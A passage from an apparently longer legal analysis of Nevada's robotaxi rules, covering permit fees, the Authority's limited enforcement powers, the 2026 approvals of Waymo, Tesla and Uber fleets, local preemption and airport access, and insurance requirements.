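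After the ride, the company must send an electronic receipt with the start and end points, the time, the distance and an itemized fare. It must also tell passengers how to contact the Authority, and it must run its own complaint system during normal business hours. A passenger who leaves a phone in a car at 2 a.m. on a Saturday may therefore have to wait until Monday for help.

The privacy rule restricts what a company may disclose about identifiable passengers. If a divorce lawyer asks Waymo where a passenger went on Friday night, Waymo must refuse unless the passenger consents or the law requires disclosure, for example through a court order. Waymo may also disclose the information if it decides it must do so to enforce its terms of use. The rule doesn't limit what the company collects or how it uses it internally, so the rule offers little protection to a passenger who objects to a camera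 in the cabin.

### Inspections and the yearly assessment

A company must have every car inspected before using it for passengers and at least once a year after that, but it can do the inspection itself. It then sends the Authority an affidavit stating that the car meets the requirements, and the Authority may issue a decal for the windshield. As with the DMV's certification, the state relies on the company's own statement.

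To apply for a permit, a company pays a fee based on how many cars it wants to use in the first year. The fee ranges from $6,000 for up to 100 cars to $500,000 for more than 7,000. In each bracket up to 7,000 cars, the fee is exactly $60 per car if the company uses the maximum number allowed in that bracket.

After the first year, the company pays an annual assessment based on its gross operating revenue in Nevada:

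| Annual revenue in Nevada | Assessment |
|---|---|
| $250,000 or less | $1,000 |
| Over $250,000, up to $500,000 | $6,000 |
| Over $500,000, up to $1 million | $20,000 |
| Over $1 million, up to $2 million | $50,000 |
| Over $2 million, up to $4 million | $100,000 |
| Over $4 million, up to $8 million | $200,000 |
| Over $8 million, up to $16 million | $400,000 |
| Over $16 million | $800,000 |

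If Waymo had fifty cars and each earned $300 a day, its annual revenue would be about $5.5 million and it would owe an assessment of $200,000. The assessment rises in steps, and one dollar of revenue past $16 million would double it. The assessment doesn't increase further after that, so a company with $160 million in revenue would owe only half a percent of that revenue. A company that gave only free rides and had no other revenue would owe $1,000. The Authority may use the assessment only to recover what it spends on regulating these companies.

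### What the Authority can't refuse or regulate

An applicant that meets the requirements is entitled to a permit. Under section 706B.130, once the Authority has a completed application and determines that the applicant qualifies, it "shall issue" the permit within 30 days. Under that section, the Authority can't refuse on the grounds that the Strip already has enough robotaxis or that taxi drivers would lose work.

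The Authority has some control over when the 30 days begin, because it decides whether an applicant has shown enough. Seven months after the notice of Zoox's application, Authority spokeswoman Teri Williams said Zoox would get its permit for paid rides once it submitted several "compliance items" that the commissioners had required, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Zoox’s Las Vegas robotaxi service moved closer to reality with federal exemption*. A company eager to launch therefore has a strong reason to cooperate at this stage.

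Section 706B.080 bars the Authority from adopting regulations that "conflict with or regulate any matter described in chapter 482A", the DMV's chapter. The Authority's inspections stay within that limit. Its staff may inspect a robotaxi at any time while it is available for rides, but only to check its markings and decal. They can't test, for example, whether the car would stop safely if a sensor failed.

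Some of the Authority's permit conditions are harder to reconcile with this limit because they restrict a company's operational design domain, which chapter 482A itself defines. Zoox's 2025 permit confined the company to a specified domain, and the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) announced that the companies it approved in August, including Waymo, would need its permission to change theirs.

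The Authority could defend the condition by arguing that it only holds each company to the service described in its application, and that section 706B.080 restricts regulations, not permits. A company could reply that the Authority can't impose through permits what the legislature has forbidden it to impose by regulation. This reply is strong against conditions on weather or speed, which limit the technology, but weaker against a map boundary, because a service area is partly a business decision.

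### When the Authority can punish a company

The Authority can impose its $100,000 fines, or suspend or revoke a permit, only if the violation is willful and the danger is unrelated to chapter 482A. Section 706B.280 also rules out criminal punishment for violations of chapter 706B. When it sets a fine, the Authority must consider the company's size, its record, the severity of the violation and any good-faith effort to fix it.

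As a result, most of the duties to passengers carry no clear penalty. If a company deliberately charged wheelchair users $5 extra, the violation would be willful but wouldn't endanger anyone, so the Authority couldn't fine it under this section. The same is true of a company that took cash or never sent receipts. A company that skipped its yearly inspections to save money and knowingly sent out cars with broken seat belts would probably meet both conditions, because the danger would have nothing to do with the driving system.

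The Authority's regulations purport to give it wider powers than this. They allow it to suspend or revoke a permit if the company fails to comply with any provision of the chapter. They also allow it to suspend a permit for up to 60 days for "good cause", which includes any event that "may endanger public safety", even if the company didn't act willfully, and with no exception for chapter 482A. But if the regulations conflict with the statute, the statute prevails, because an agency can't use a regulation to give itself a power that the statute withholds.

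### A fault in the driving software

Suppose a software update makes Waymo's cars yield late to pedestrians in crosswalks on the Strip, and Waymo keeps the fleet running after its engineers find out.

To punish Waymo, the Authority would need to find a violation of chapter 706B. The best candidate is section 706B.170, which forbids a company from connecting passengers to a car that doesn't comply with chapter 482A. That section may not be enough, because chapter 482A, read literally, doesn't require an empty car to be capable of obeying traffic law.

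The Authority would also have to show that the violation was willful. Section 706B.280 refers to violations committed by "a fully autonomous vehicle", but a car can't intend anything, so willfulness depends on what Waymo knew. A fault nobody knew about wouldn't qualify, but Waymo knew about this one and kept operating, which could well be willful.

The hardest condition to meet is that the danger must be unrelated to chapter 482A. The legislature seems to have meant to leave faults in the driving system to the DMV. Relying on section 706B.170 would make the condition even harder for the Authority to meet, because it would have to prove that the car broke chapter 482A and then argue that the danger had nothing to do with that chapter.

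Conversely, the Authority could argue that a failure to yield to pedestrians is "unrelated to the provisions" of chapter 482A if no provision of that chapter requires an empty car to be capable of yielding. This argument is probably wrong, because chapter 482A governs how driving systems perform a driver's duties, and a danger can be related to a chapter that doesn't prohibit it. The Authority would also still have to find some other provision of chapter 706B that Waymo had violated.

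The Authority therefore probably couldn't fine Waymo or revoke its permit, even though Waymo knew that its cars were endangering pedestrians. The DMV could act if it found that Waymo had violated the DMV's own chapter of state law, but each fine can be at most $2,500. Police could write tickets for individual failures to yield, and NHTSA has separate powers over vehicle defects.

The Authority's most practical option would be the 60-day suspension in its regulations. Waymo could ask a court to lift the suspension and, given the wording of the statute, would have a good chance of winning. But the cars could be off the road for weeks unless the court acted quickly.

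## How Waymo won approval for up to 1,000 vehicles

Waymo applied for its network company permit on June 8, 2026, and the Authority's three commissioners unanimously approved it on August 20, allowing the fleet of up to 1,000 vehicles that Waymo had requested. A group of Las Vegas taxi companies had tried to join the case, arguing that the Authority should consider how thousands of robotaxis would affect their industry and how Waymo's cars had performed in other cities. The Authority replied that neither issue could determine whether Waymo got a permit.

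### From the notice to the vote

On June 16, the Nevada Transportation Authority published notice of Waymo's application, Docket 26-06007. Waymo wanted to use up to 1,000 vehicles in Clark County in the first twelve months after receiving its permit. It had asked the Authority to keep parts of the application confidential, so the public could read only a redacted version. Objectors had until July 16 to file a protest.

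According to the August meeting papers in the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026), the taxi companies, including Nevada Yellow Cab, asked for a copy of the application on June 30 and received a heavily redacted one two weeks later. On July 16, the deadline, they petitioned to intervene, which would have made them parties to the case with the right to present evidence. Waymo opposed the petition a week later, and Vaughn Hartung, the Authority's chairman, denied it on July 28.

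The commissioners therefore approved Waymo's application at an ordinary public meeting, without a hearing at which opponents could present evidence. The application was item 64 on an agenda of more than 80 items, most of them about tow trucks, limousines and citations. Members of the public could speak for up to three minutes each.

The vote came 73 days after Waymo applied, but the Authority's 30-day limit for issuing a permit doesn't start when a company applies.

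### The taxi companies' petition

Under the Authority's regulations, an outsider who objects to an application must file a "protest", and can then ask to become a party if the Authority holds a hearing. The taxi companies had filed a petition but no protest, and Waymo argued that the Authority should reject the petition for that reason alone. Hartung treated the petition as a protest anyway, but found that it raised no objection the Authority could act on. He saw no public interest in holding a hearing, so the companies could not become parties.

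Filing the right document would probably not have helped. When the same companies objected to Uber's application on August 13, they filed both a protest and a petition. Hartung rejected both the next day, largely on the grounds he had given in Waymo's case.

The companies also complained that they couldn't check Waymo's application. They wrote that Waymo had redacted entire pages and withheld information such as where it planned to operate. Waymo replied that it had redacted only narrow portions, to protect its technology and business plans. Hartung read the full application on July 27 and found every redaction justified.

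That added a second review of the redactions, but it left the companies with a nearly impossible task. To get a hearing, they had to identify something missing or inaccurate in the application, or a requirement that Waymo had failed to meet, and only the Authority could find faults on the redacted pages.

The companies based their safety argument on three recent events. Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis after some drove into closed highway work zones. Several of its cars had become disabled or trapped in traffic around San Francisco's July 4 celebrations. NHTSA had also demanded information from robotaxi developers about cars that interfered with emergency crews. Waymo responded that the companies were repeating news reports and had no expertise in automated driving.

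Hartung didn't decide whether the reports were accurate, because he concluded it made no difference. In his reading, chapter 706B doesn't make the "historical safety performance" of a company's driving system a condition for a permit. He pointed out that the Authority's inspection and enforcement rules apply before a car enters service and after the company has its permit.

This is a reasonable reading of the statute, which leaves driving technology to the Nevada DMV. But because the DMV relies on self-certification, Waymo could satisfy both agencies without either judging whether the company's safety record in other cities was good enough.

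### The conditions

The August vote didn't allow Waymo to start charging passengers immediately. The Authority's staff first had to verify that it had met the conditions for its permit, number AVNC 003. The main conditions come from the draft order in the meeting papers and from the announcement that the Nevada Transportation Authority published the day after the vote:

- Waymo may carry passengers only in Clark County, and only within its approved operational design domain.
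- Its fleet may not exceed 1,000 vehicles.
- It must give the Authority an inspection affidavit and an annual inspection report for each vehicle.
- It must file its rates before offering rides to the public.
- It must tell the Authority when its passenger app is finished, so that staff can review the app before paid rides begin.
- It must give first responders in its service area an emergency contact who is available 24 hours a day.
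- It needs the Authority's approval before it changes its operational design domain, map boundary or operating parameters.
- It needs separate permission from the county to serve Harry Reid International Airport.

The draft order doesn't include the emergency contact, so the commissioners apparently added it at the meeting. It addresses one practical problem behind the taxi companies' complaint. If a driverless Waymo blocks a fire station exit at 3 a.m., firefighters can now call someone, although the condition sets no deadline for moving the car.

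Although the permit is for Clark County, the condition on changes means Waymo can't expand freely within the county. For example, Waymo would need the Authority's approval before extending its service north of Sahara Avenue into downtown Las Vegas, even if it added no cars.

The fleet limit seems to count every vehicle Waymo has in its passenger service, not just those on the road, so if 100 of its 1,000 vehicles were being repaired, Waymo couldn't bring in 100 others in their place. It could presumably replace a car it had permanently retired. The draft order doesn't specify whether cars Waymo uses only for testing count.

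The draft order and the announcement give different deadlines. The draft order gave Waymo 120 days from the date of the order to meet its conditions, which would be December 18 if the Authority issued the order on the day of the vote. According to the announcement, Waymo had to start operating within 120 days of receiving the permit. The difference mattered little because Waymo began inviting the public only 25 days after the vote.

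The announcement came before the permit and doesn't give the permit's date. If the Authority required a permit for Waymo's first public rides, as it had for Zoox's free rides, its staff must have issued the permit between August 20 and September 14.

### Tesla's ten cars

Tesla took a different approach, applying for 5,000 vehicles on June 3 and asking nine days later for temporary permission to start a limited service while its application was pending. Commissioner Louis Csoka granted the request on June 25, and the Authority issued a temporary permit on July 27.

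The permit allowed Tesla to operate ten cars, only in the Strip corridor. Tesla had to mark them "Robotaxi" and tell passengers before each trip that the car was driverless. The Nevada Transportation Authority also restricted which roads Tesla could use based on their speed limits, so a Tesla driving at 40 mph on a freeway with a 65 mph limit would have broken the rule. Fortune incorrectly reported this restriction as a ban on driving above 45 mph.

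The permit also required "appropriate human supervision" in accordance with SAE's standards. This condition may have meant little for a level 4 car, which doesn't need a supervisor.

Tesla's request for 5,000 vehicles was separate from the request that led to the ten-car limit, although Fortune described the limit as a surprise after the larger request. Csoka's June order stated that it neither limited nor guaranteed a final approval. In August, Tesla received approval for 5,000 vehicles, and the draft order no longer included the Strip and 45 mph restrictions.

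Waymo probably had no temporary permit. Tesla's August draft order describes the company's temporary permission in detail, but Waymo's mentions nothing similar. Waymo may not have needed a permit for its employee rides that summer.

### Why the total is 7,000

The commissioners approved a third application, from Uber subsidiary Aviari Services, on August 20. The dates of the public notices are from the Nevada Transportation Authority's *2026 Public Notices* (2026).

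| | Tesla | Waymo | Aviari (Uber) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application filed | June 3 | June 8 | July 10 |
| Public notice | June 5 | June 16 | July 13 |
| Days from filing to vote | 78 | 73 | 41 |
| Vehicles requested | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Vehicles approved | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The three limits add up to 7,000 vehicles, but some reports gave the total as 8,000. Ranked News' *Tesla, Uber, and Waymo all get the OK* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch story, listed limits of 5,000, 1,000 and 1,000 alongside the higher total. OECD's *Nevada Approves Large-Scale Robotaxi Deployment by Tesla, Uber, and Waymo* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, repeated the 8,000 figure. The extra 1,000 looks like an addition error. Zoox's separate permit can't explain it because it covers only 100 vehicles.

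Another error was a Tesla investor's report, which Moon passed on, that Tesla's permit covered the whole state. The Authority limited all three companies to Clark County.

The companies' limits add up to 7,000 vehicles, but the actual number of cars could be lower. According to Ranked News, Uber plans to use its permit through partnerships with Motional and Zoox. If Zoox offered the same pod through its own app and Uber's, that pod might count toward both companies' limits. The companies may also stay well below their limits. Eric Early, chief engineer of Tesla's Cybercab, called 5,000 a ceiling and said Tesla would be "extremely happy" to reach 2,500 within the year.

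### Whether the Authority can cap a fleet

Waymo, Tesla and Uber each got the number of vehicles they requested, so none of them had much reason to challenge its limit. The question would matter if Waymo wanted more than 1,000 vehicles and the Authority refused.

The taxi companies argued that the Authority could limit robotaxis and had to consider doing so. Nevada limits the number of taxis in Clark County because too many could worsen service, add to congestion and put financial pressure on companies to cut corners on safety. The companies said robotaxis have the same effect on the market as taxis, since both carry paying passengers on the same streets. They also noted that state law directs the Authority to regulate fairly and to discourage competition that harms the public or existing carriers. In their view, approving thousands of robotaxis without considering the number would therefore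 let their operators avoid a limit that applies to every taxi company.

Even if the economic claims were right, the argument has a legal problem. The duty to discourage harmful competition and the limit on taxis both come from chapter 706. Section 706B.110 bars the Authority from applying that chapter to a robotaxi company operating under chapter 706B. Hartung acknowledged that this treats the two industries differently but concluded that the legislature had chosen that result.

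The taxi companies could reply that the section protects a company "who operates" under chapter 706B, and that a company still waiting for its permit isn't operating yet. But it would be odd for the Authority to judge an application by the taxi rules and then have to ignore those rules once it issued the permit. The legislature also wrote separate requirements for robotaxi permits, and it is hard to see why if the taxi rules applied too.

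Hartung's reasoning also makes it difficult for the Authority to set its own fleet limit. If the Authority can't refuse a permit because the county already has enough robotaxis, it shouldn't be able to refuse a larger fleet for that reason either. Csoka took the same view in Tesla's case, writing that the market "cannot be a consideration". Waymo could quote two of the three commissioners against any attempt to limit its fleet on economic grounds.

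The Authority could still defend the 1,000-car limit by arguing that Waymo chose the number. The application fee depends on the number of cars planned for the first year, so it would make little sense if a company could pay for 1,000 cars and then use 3,000.

Another item on the August agenda supports this explanation. TEVVO, a ride-hailing company with human drivers, had applied under the separate rules for that industry. The draft order for TEVVO limited it to 100 drivers in its first two years. According to the order, TEVVO had requested this limit and paid the matching fee.

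This is a good defense of a limit the company requested, but it wouldn't justify one the Authority chose. Suppose Waymo applies in February 2027 to add 500 cars and pays the higher fee. If it still meets the requirements, the Authority should have to approve the application, even if taxi drivers are losing work.

The same defense is also a reason for the limit to expire after the first year, when the number of cars no longer affects what a company owes. The agenda and the announcement both describe the limit as applying to the first twelve months, which fits this reasoning, but the restriction in Waymo's draft order has no end date. If the Authority tried to enforce it in the second year, Waymo would have a strong argument that nothing in chapter 706B supports it.

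Tesla's ten-car limit is harder to justify as the company's own choice, because the June order doesn't show who proposed the number. The Authority's best answer would be that it had no duty to let Tesla start early, so it could attach stricter conditions if it did. But the order cites no specific section of chapter 706B that allows temporary permission, and if the Authority had no power to grant it, that argument fails.

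### Drivers' work and traffic

Some of the clearest objections about drivers' jobs came from residents in Tesla's case. William Fernandes of Las Vegas wrote that thousands of people depended on driving taxis, limousines and ride-hailing cars, and asked for a study of the effects on earnings and employment before any approval. Robert McGaha, another Nevada resident, questioned whether the county needed more robotaxis when Uber and Lyft drivers already served it well. His complaint was partly about Tesla itself, and he cited Waymo as a company that had published extensive safety data. In Waymo's case, the taxi companies warned that approval could put them out of business and thousands of their employees out of work.

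Whether this happens depends first on how large the robotaxi fleets become. The taxi companies counted about 3,530 authorized taxis in Clark County, so 7,000 robotaxis would outnumber them by almost two to one. But the companies also said that they run "more than 1,000" taxis and that these are nearly half of those on the road, although 1,000 is only 28% of 3,530. If both claims are roughly right, many authorized taxis are not in use, and 7,000 robotaxis would outnumber the working taxis by even more.

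But Waymo started with only a few dozen vehicles. If it had fifty, there was one Waymo for every 70 authorized taxis, too few to do much damage to the taxi industry. The comparison with taxis also leaves out Uber and Lyft's human drivers, so it exaggerates robotaxis' potential share of the whole market.

Not every robotaxi ride replaces a ride with a human driver, though the taxi companies wrote as if it did, describing each robotaxi passenger as someone "no longer transported by a licensed taxicab". Some of these passengers would otherwise have walked, driven themselves or stayed at their hotel. Others may take a short ride just to try a driverless car, which is plausible in a city that had 38.5 million visitors in 2025, according to Fortune.

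Waymo understated how much it competes with taxis when it told the Authority that it wasn't in the same on-demand market. A guest leaving the Venetian for Allegiant Stadium can choose either. But Waymo was right that the rules on soliciting and taxi stands protect some of the taxis' business, so someone who walks out of a hotel and joins the taxi line is still likely to take a taxi.

For this reason, ride-hailing drivers may have more to lose than taxi drivers. Their passengers already book through an app, and switching to Waymo takes little effort. Uber's permit adds to the risk because Uber can send a driverless Motional car to customers in its own app who would otherwise have gotten a human driver.

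The effect on traffic is less clear. If a couple takes a Waymo instead of a taxi, the number of trips stays the same. Traffic increases if they would otherwise have walked, or if the car has to drive a long way empty to reach them. A Waymo that drives two miles to pick them up and then three miles to the stadium adds five miles of driving, compared with three if they had used their own car. Taxis also drive empty between passengers, so robotaxis would make this problem worse only if they did so more often or attracted many new trips. Limiting the number of cars is a crude way to control traffic because it doesn't limit how far each car drives.

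Robotaxis could also prevent some deaths. Mothers Against Drunk Driving wrote to the Authority on August 12 in support of "safe and regulated" autonomous vehicles, without endorsing any particular technology. According to its letter, crashes killed 417 people in Nevada in 2024, and 33% of these deaths, or about 138, involved a driver impaired by alcohol. Taxis already give drunk visitors an alternative to driving, so the extra benefit comes from people who would have driven drunk if a robotaxi hadn't been available. The letter includes no estimate of how many there are.

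The Authority could not decide Waymo's application based on any of these effects, and Waymo told the taxi companies to take their complaints about competition to the legislature. After the vote, Kristopher Sanchez, who directs the state department that includes the Authority, said he supported the Authority's commitment to review the rules as robotaxi companies grow and adjust them when appropriate. The Authority can change its own regulations, but only the legislature can make the county's need for robotaxis a condition for a permit.

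## What the county, the cities and the airport may require

Clark County can't set its own safety test for Waymo's cars or charge a fee for each one on the Strip, but at Harry Reid International Airport, which it owns, it can charge Waymo for access and decide where the cars stop. Nevada's 2017 act preempts local rules on robotaxis, which means it bars local governments from making their own. The preemption appears in both the DMV's chapter and the Authority's, but only the Authority's has an exception for airports.

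### The two provisions

Section 482A.110, which the Nevada Legislature added to the DMV's chapter, gives the DMV exclusive power over driving technology and voids any rule on that technology from another agency or a local government. If the City of Las Vegas required robotaxis to carry a particular sensor, Waymo wouldn't have to comply. The section also bars local governments from imposing any tax, fee or "other requirement" on an autonomous vehicle or a person who operates one.

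If a network company is operating within its state permit, section 706B.290 of the Nevada Revised Statutes bars local governments from taxing it, charging it fees or requiring it to get a local permit. They also can't impose other requirements on it unless those requirements apply generally to everyone who operates a motor vehicle in the area. The main exceptions are for ordinary business licenses and airports.

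Ride-hailing companies with human drivers have similar protection, with the same exception for business licenses. The text on FindLaw also includes the term "monitored autonomous vehicle provider", which may apply to the supervised cars Motional offered through Uber.

Of the two robotaxi provisions, only section 706B.290 has exceptions for airports, business licenses and rules that apply to everyone. Those exceptions begin "Nothing in this section", so they don't expressly limit section 482A.110. Read literally, the law would let Waymo refuse to pay an airport fee or even ignore a city's parking rules.

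A court would almost certainly reject that reading. The legislature passed both provisions in the same act, and every car a network company uses is an autonomous vehicle, so the exceptions would have no effect if section 482A.110 overrode them. Courts also tend to prefer a specific provision to a general one.

### Business licenses

Waymo almost certainly needed a Clark County business license, because the stadium, the airport and most of the Strip are in the unincorporated area that the county governs. Clark County's *Application Checklist* (2026) lists a one-time application fee of $45, plus a license fee that depends on what the business does. A company with several activities may need several licenses.

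The City of Las Vegas licenses businesses separately, under Title 6 of its municipal code. Waymo's launch area stopped at Sahara Avenue, where the Strip meets the city limits, so Waymo may not have needed a city license at first. *Waymo Expands Driverless Robotaxi Service to Las Vegas Airport* (McCarthy, 2026) includes downtown, which is inside the city, in the service area. This was probably a mistake, because Waymo still gave the area as 24 square miles. If Waymo expands downtown, it will probably need the city's license. It needs a state business license wherever in Nevada it operates.

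Clark County requires every Uber and Lyft driver to hold a county business license. Waymo's robotaxis have no drivers to license, so the county sells fewer licenses for the same number of cars, and it can't make up the difference with a fee on each car.

The county might try to do so by creating a "driverless passenger service" license that cost $1,000 per car, arguing that it already sets license fees by activity. But the exception covers only licenses and fees that the county applies in the same way to other businesses, and a high fee that only robotaxi companies paid would look like the special fee the section forbids. Charging Waymo on the same basis as a limousine company would be much easier to defend.

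### The state tax on fares

Under Chapter 372B of the Nevada Revised Statutes, a robotaxi network company owes the state an excise tax of 3% of the total fare, including surcharges and card fees. The tax on a $20 fare is 60 cents, and a free ride has no fare to tax. Taxis and ride-hailing companies pay the same rate.

If Waymo had fifty cars that each earned $300 a day, it would owe about $164,000 a year in tax. The first $5 million the state collects from passenger carriers in each two-year budget period goes to the State Highway Fund, and the rest goes to the general fund. The section that divides the money doesn't list the robotaxi tax among its sources, which looks like a drafting oversight because the robotaxi section directs the money there. Either way, the chapter gives Clark County no share.

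### How Waymo got into the airport

Section 706B.290 allows an airport to require a permit, charge a fee and impose "any other requirement to operate at the airport". The last phrase probably allows the county to limit how many Waymos enter the airport at once or require the company to keep staff there, although it could do neither on the Strip. The county would have more trouble requiring a particular sensor, because Waymo could argue that section 482A.110 leaves technology to the DMV.

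The county has used its control over the airport to limit ride services before. In 2015, Uber and Lyft couldn't serve the airport, then called McCarran, until county commissioners voted in October to allow temporary business licenses. By then, officials had fined nearly 900 drivers $100 each for airport trips, according to Insurance Journal (2015). Lyft started airport rides within days of the vote. Uber waited until December because it objected to permit language that could have exposed its drivers' identities, according to a later Insurance Journal story (2015).

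Since announcing its Las Vegas plans, Waymo had hoped to serve the airport, according to Future Transport-News' *Waymo to launch in Las Vegas, Detroit and San Diego*. Its permit application to the Nevada Transportation Authority named both Harry Reid and the smaller Henderson Executive Airport. In August the Authority included Harry Reid in the approved operating area but left decisions about access to the county's Department of Aviation.

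When Zoox began airport rides in September, it was the only robotaxi company the county had authorized, according to AviationPros' *Zoox Launches First Fully Driverless Robotaxi Service at Las Vegas Airport*. In a statement published in Electronics360's *Zoox robotaxi deployment begins in Las Vegas* (2026), James Chrisley, the county's director of aviation, called the service a chance to help shape how new technologies fit into a complex airport.

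Waymo followed on October 21, letting riders travel between the airport and anywhere in its service area. Waymo said it would pick up and drop off riders in dedicated autonomous vehicle zones on the ground level, called Level Zero, at Terminals 1 and 3. Most of Zoox's locations are on the same level, but its Terminal 1 dropoff is beside the departures check-in area, according to KTNV's *Zoox robotaxis now picking up and dropping off travelers*.

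Waymo's cars can stop on Level Zero at Harry Reid International Airport, but the airport's *Landside Operations Operating Directive* (2023) bans ride-hailing cars with human drivers from that level. It also bans taxis from Level Zero at Terminal 1. The county may have changed these rules since then.

### What the airport charges

Waymo's announcement did not include its airport fee or the terms of its agreement with the county. The airport's general rules are the best available guide to both.

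The 2023 directive requires every company that charges fares to sign an operating permit with the Department of Aviation. It has no category for robotaxis, though they could fit under "All Other Commercial Operators". Many of its rules are written for human drivers, such as the requirement that a company exercise reasonable control over its drivers' conduct and appearance. The county therefore probably wrote some separate terms for Waymo and Zoox, as it has for ride-hailing and for people who rent out their own cars.

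Harry Reid International Airport's *Automated Vehicle Identification* page sets out the standard fees for commercial vehicles:

| Vehicle or operator | Fee |
|---|---|
| Holds up to eight people, including any driver | $2.40 for up to an hour |
| Same vehicle, staying longer | $4.50 for each extra 15 minutes |
| Taxi | $2.40 per trip |
| Company without an agreement | $50 for up to an hour |

If Waymo pays the standard rate, each visit costs it $2.40. The fee could apply to dropoffs as well as pickups, because Waymo's dropoff zones are on Level Zero and not at the departures curb, where limousines can drop off passengers for free. Waymo could save money by dropping off one passenger and picking up another on the same visit.

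Passengers may end up paying the fee. Zoox warned that it might add location-based charges at the airport, the Sphere and T-Mobile Arena, according to KTNV's *Zoox to begin charging for robotaxi rides in Las Vegas*. If Waymo added $2.40 to a fare, the state's 3% tax would apply to it too.

The standard permit runs from month to month, and either side can end it with 30 days' notice. The director of aviation can also remove a company that breaks the airport's rules. If Waymo's agreement has similar terms, the county could end Waymo's airport service within a month without proving that the cars are unsafe. The Authority has less power over Waymo's permit for the rest of the county.

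### A race, a street ban and a hotel

If the county closes the Strip to all traffic for a Formula One race, Waymo has to stay out too. Section 706B.290 allows rules that apply generally, and nothing in Nevada's robotaxi law suggests that the legislature meant to exempt driverless cars from such a closure.

The case is harder if the county lets taxis through. Waymo could argue that the closure no longer applies to everyone who operates a motor vehicle, and that the county is favoring Waymo's competitors. The county could reply that it treats a Waymo the same as an Uber or a family car. The county's position is sensible, but Waymo's is closer to the words of the statute. However, under an equally strict reading, a closure that let ambulances through would also be invalid against Waymo, so a court would probably allow some exceptions.

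The county also couldn't require Waymo to program each closure into its software, because that would be a rule about technology. But it could send Waymo the closure map and rely on the company's interest in keeping its cars away from the closures.

If robotaxis kept blocking a public street that leads to a casino's driveway and the county banned only robotaxis from that street, the ban would be invalid under both provisions. It would still be invalid if the county defended it as ordinary traffic control, because neither provision is limited to rules about technology. Rewording the ban to cover "vehicles with nobody in the driver's seat" wouldn't help, because it would still apply only to driverless cars.

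A ban on passenger pickups by taxis, Ubers and robotaxis would be fairer, but it might also be unenforceable against Waymo. The statute requires a rule to apply to everyone who operates a motor vehicle, and this one would exempt private cars. The county's legally safest option is to ban all stopping on the street, which would also inconvenience residents dropping off friends.

If the driveway is on the hotel's land, the hotel can turn Waymo away, because both provisions restrict only governments. It could admit Zoox and refuse Waymo, or charge Waymo for a pickup spot. But it can't bar Waymo from the public street outside, where a Waymo may stop wherever other cars may. Other venues may welcome the company, as Allegiant Stadium did; Waymo (2026) announced a dedicated pickup and dropoff area there.

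A public landowner has a weaker case for refusing robotaxis. The public agency that owns the Las Vegas Convention Center could argue that it was acting as an ordinary property owner. But airports are also public property, and the legislature still thought they needed an express exception. It made no such exception for convention centers, which is a good argument for Waymo.

### State rules and local control

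A single state rule is more practical in Las Vegas because even a trip of a few minutes, such as from the Venetian to a downtown casino, can cross from the county's jurisdiction into the city's. If each could require its own permit, a passenger might have to change cars at the boundary on Sahara Avenue. Separate equipment rules would be worse, because the same car would have to satisfy all of them.

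In the Nevada Transportation Authority's August announcement, state director Kristopher Sanchez defended the current system as "a clear process for innovation" that maintains oversight. Las Vegas mayor Shelley Berkley welcomed Waymo's plans in 2025, but she didn't address preemption in her statement, so it's unclear from that statement whether she thinks the city should have a say over the company.

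The county has been less comfortable with robotaxis. In *Tesla asked Las Vegas for 5,000 robotaxi permits* (Gioino, 2026), a spokesperson said the county doesn't authorize them but is "directly impacted" by them, and named the fire department, business licensing and the airport. Gioino described the county as dealing with the effects without a formal role in setting the terms. That is broadly true on the streets, but the county does have a formal role at the airport. The spokesperson didn't ask for more power and said the county was working out how best to "facilitate" the service.

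The county still has a good case for more power. Its firefighters have to get around stalled robotaxis, and its staff are more likely than a state agency to know which hotel exits jam after a concert. The county could also respond to a problem in weeks instead of waiting for the next legislative session. It has to deal with these problems without receiving any of the fare tax.

Some of these problems can be solved without giving local governments power over robotaxis. The Authority already requires Waymo to give first responders a 24-hour contact, and the legislature could share the fare tax with the county without changing either preemption provision.

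The more serious problem is that preemption in Nevada sometimes leaves nobody able to make a rule. Neither the DMV nor the Authority can add a test of whether robotaxis make way for fire trucks, and preemption keeps the county from adding one. The usual argument for preemption, that one state standard is better than a dozen local ones, doesn't help when no state agency can set the standard. This is a strong argument for giving some public body that power, though not necessarily the county. The DMV would be the better choice for driving technology, because a car needs to recognize a fire truck in every city and county. Local control makes more sense for curbs and street access, where conditions differ from one hotel to the next and the county could apply the same rules to taxis, Ubers and robotaxis.

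## Insurance, and who pays after a crash

Neither Nevada agency tests how a robotaxi drives before it carries passengers, so anyone it injures depends on the rules about who pays. Nevada requires $5 million in coverage before a company tests autonomous vehicles, and at least $1.5 million per crash while a robotaxi company is providing rides. Neither requirement applies when a robotaxi already in service is driving empty and waiting for a customer.

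### The two amounts

Under section 482A.060 of Nevada's autonomous vehicle law, a company must give the DMV proof of $5 million in insurance or self-insurance (a promise to pay claims from its own money) before its first test on a public road. It can instead deposit $5 million in cash or post a bond or similar security. The section doesn't specify whether the $5 million is for each crash or for all of the company's tests together, and the amount doesn't rise with the number of cars.

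Section 706B.300 of the Nevada Revised Statutes requires a company carrying passengers under a permit to have at least $1.5 million in insurance for any one crash that occurs "while providing transportation services". That single sum has to cover deaths, injuries to passengers as well as pedestrians, and damage to other people's property, but not damage to Waymo's own car.

The testing amount is more than three times as high, but it may provide less if there are several crashes. Four crashes at $1.5 million each would cost $6 million. The requirement for passenger service would cover all of them, while a $5 million total for testing would fall $1 million short.

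### Waymo's policy

A network company can buy its insurance from an insurer licensed in Nevada, or use a specially licensed broker to buy from one that isn't. The statute also allows self-insurance if the company meets criteria set by the Authority. But the Authority's regulations have no section on these criteria, and they require every applicant to file a copy of its insurance policy. A company that wanted to self-insure would probably need an exception, which the Authority can grant for good cause.

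Waymo therefore probably filed a policy. The policy had to name the Authority as an additional insured, which would normally protect the Authority if someone sued it over a crash.

It is unclear whether the public can read this policy. Documents that a company files with the Nevada Transportation Authority become public unless the law or the Authority keeps them confidential. According to the Authority's notice, anyone can view a redacted version of Waymo's application at the Authority's Las Vegas office. When Hartung approved the redactions in July, he called them proprietary or confidential information but didn't list the documents they came from, so his ruling doesn't show whether a visitor could find out who insures Waymo or whether it has more than the minimum coverage.

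Waymo's draft order in the Nevada Transportation Authority's August meeting papers has no insurance condition, while the draft order for Uber's subsidiary Aviari requires insurance that meets section 706B.300. The difference probably has no legal effect, because the statute applies to both companies. The Authority's announcement also listed insurance among the requirements for all the companies it approved. Waymo may have already filed an acceptable policy.

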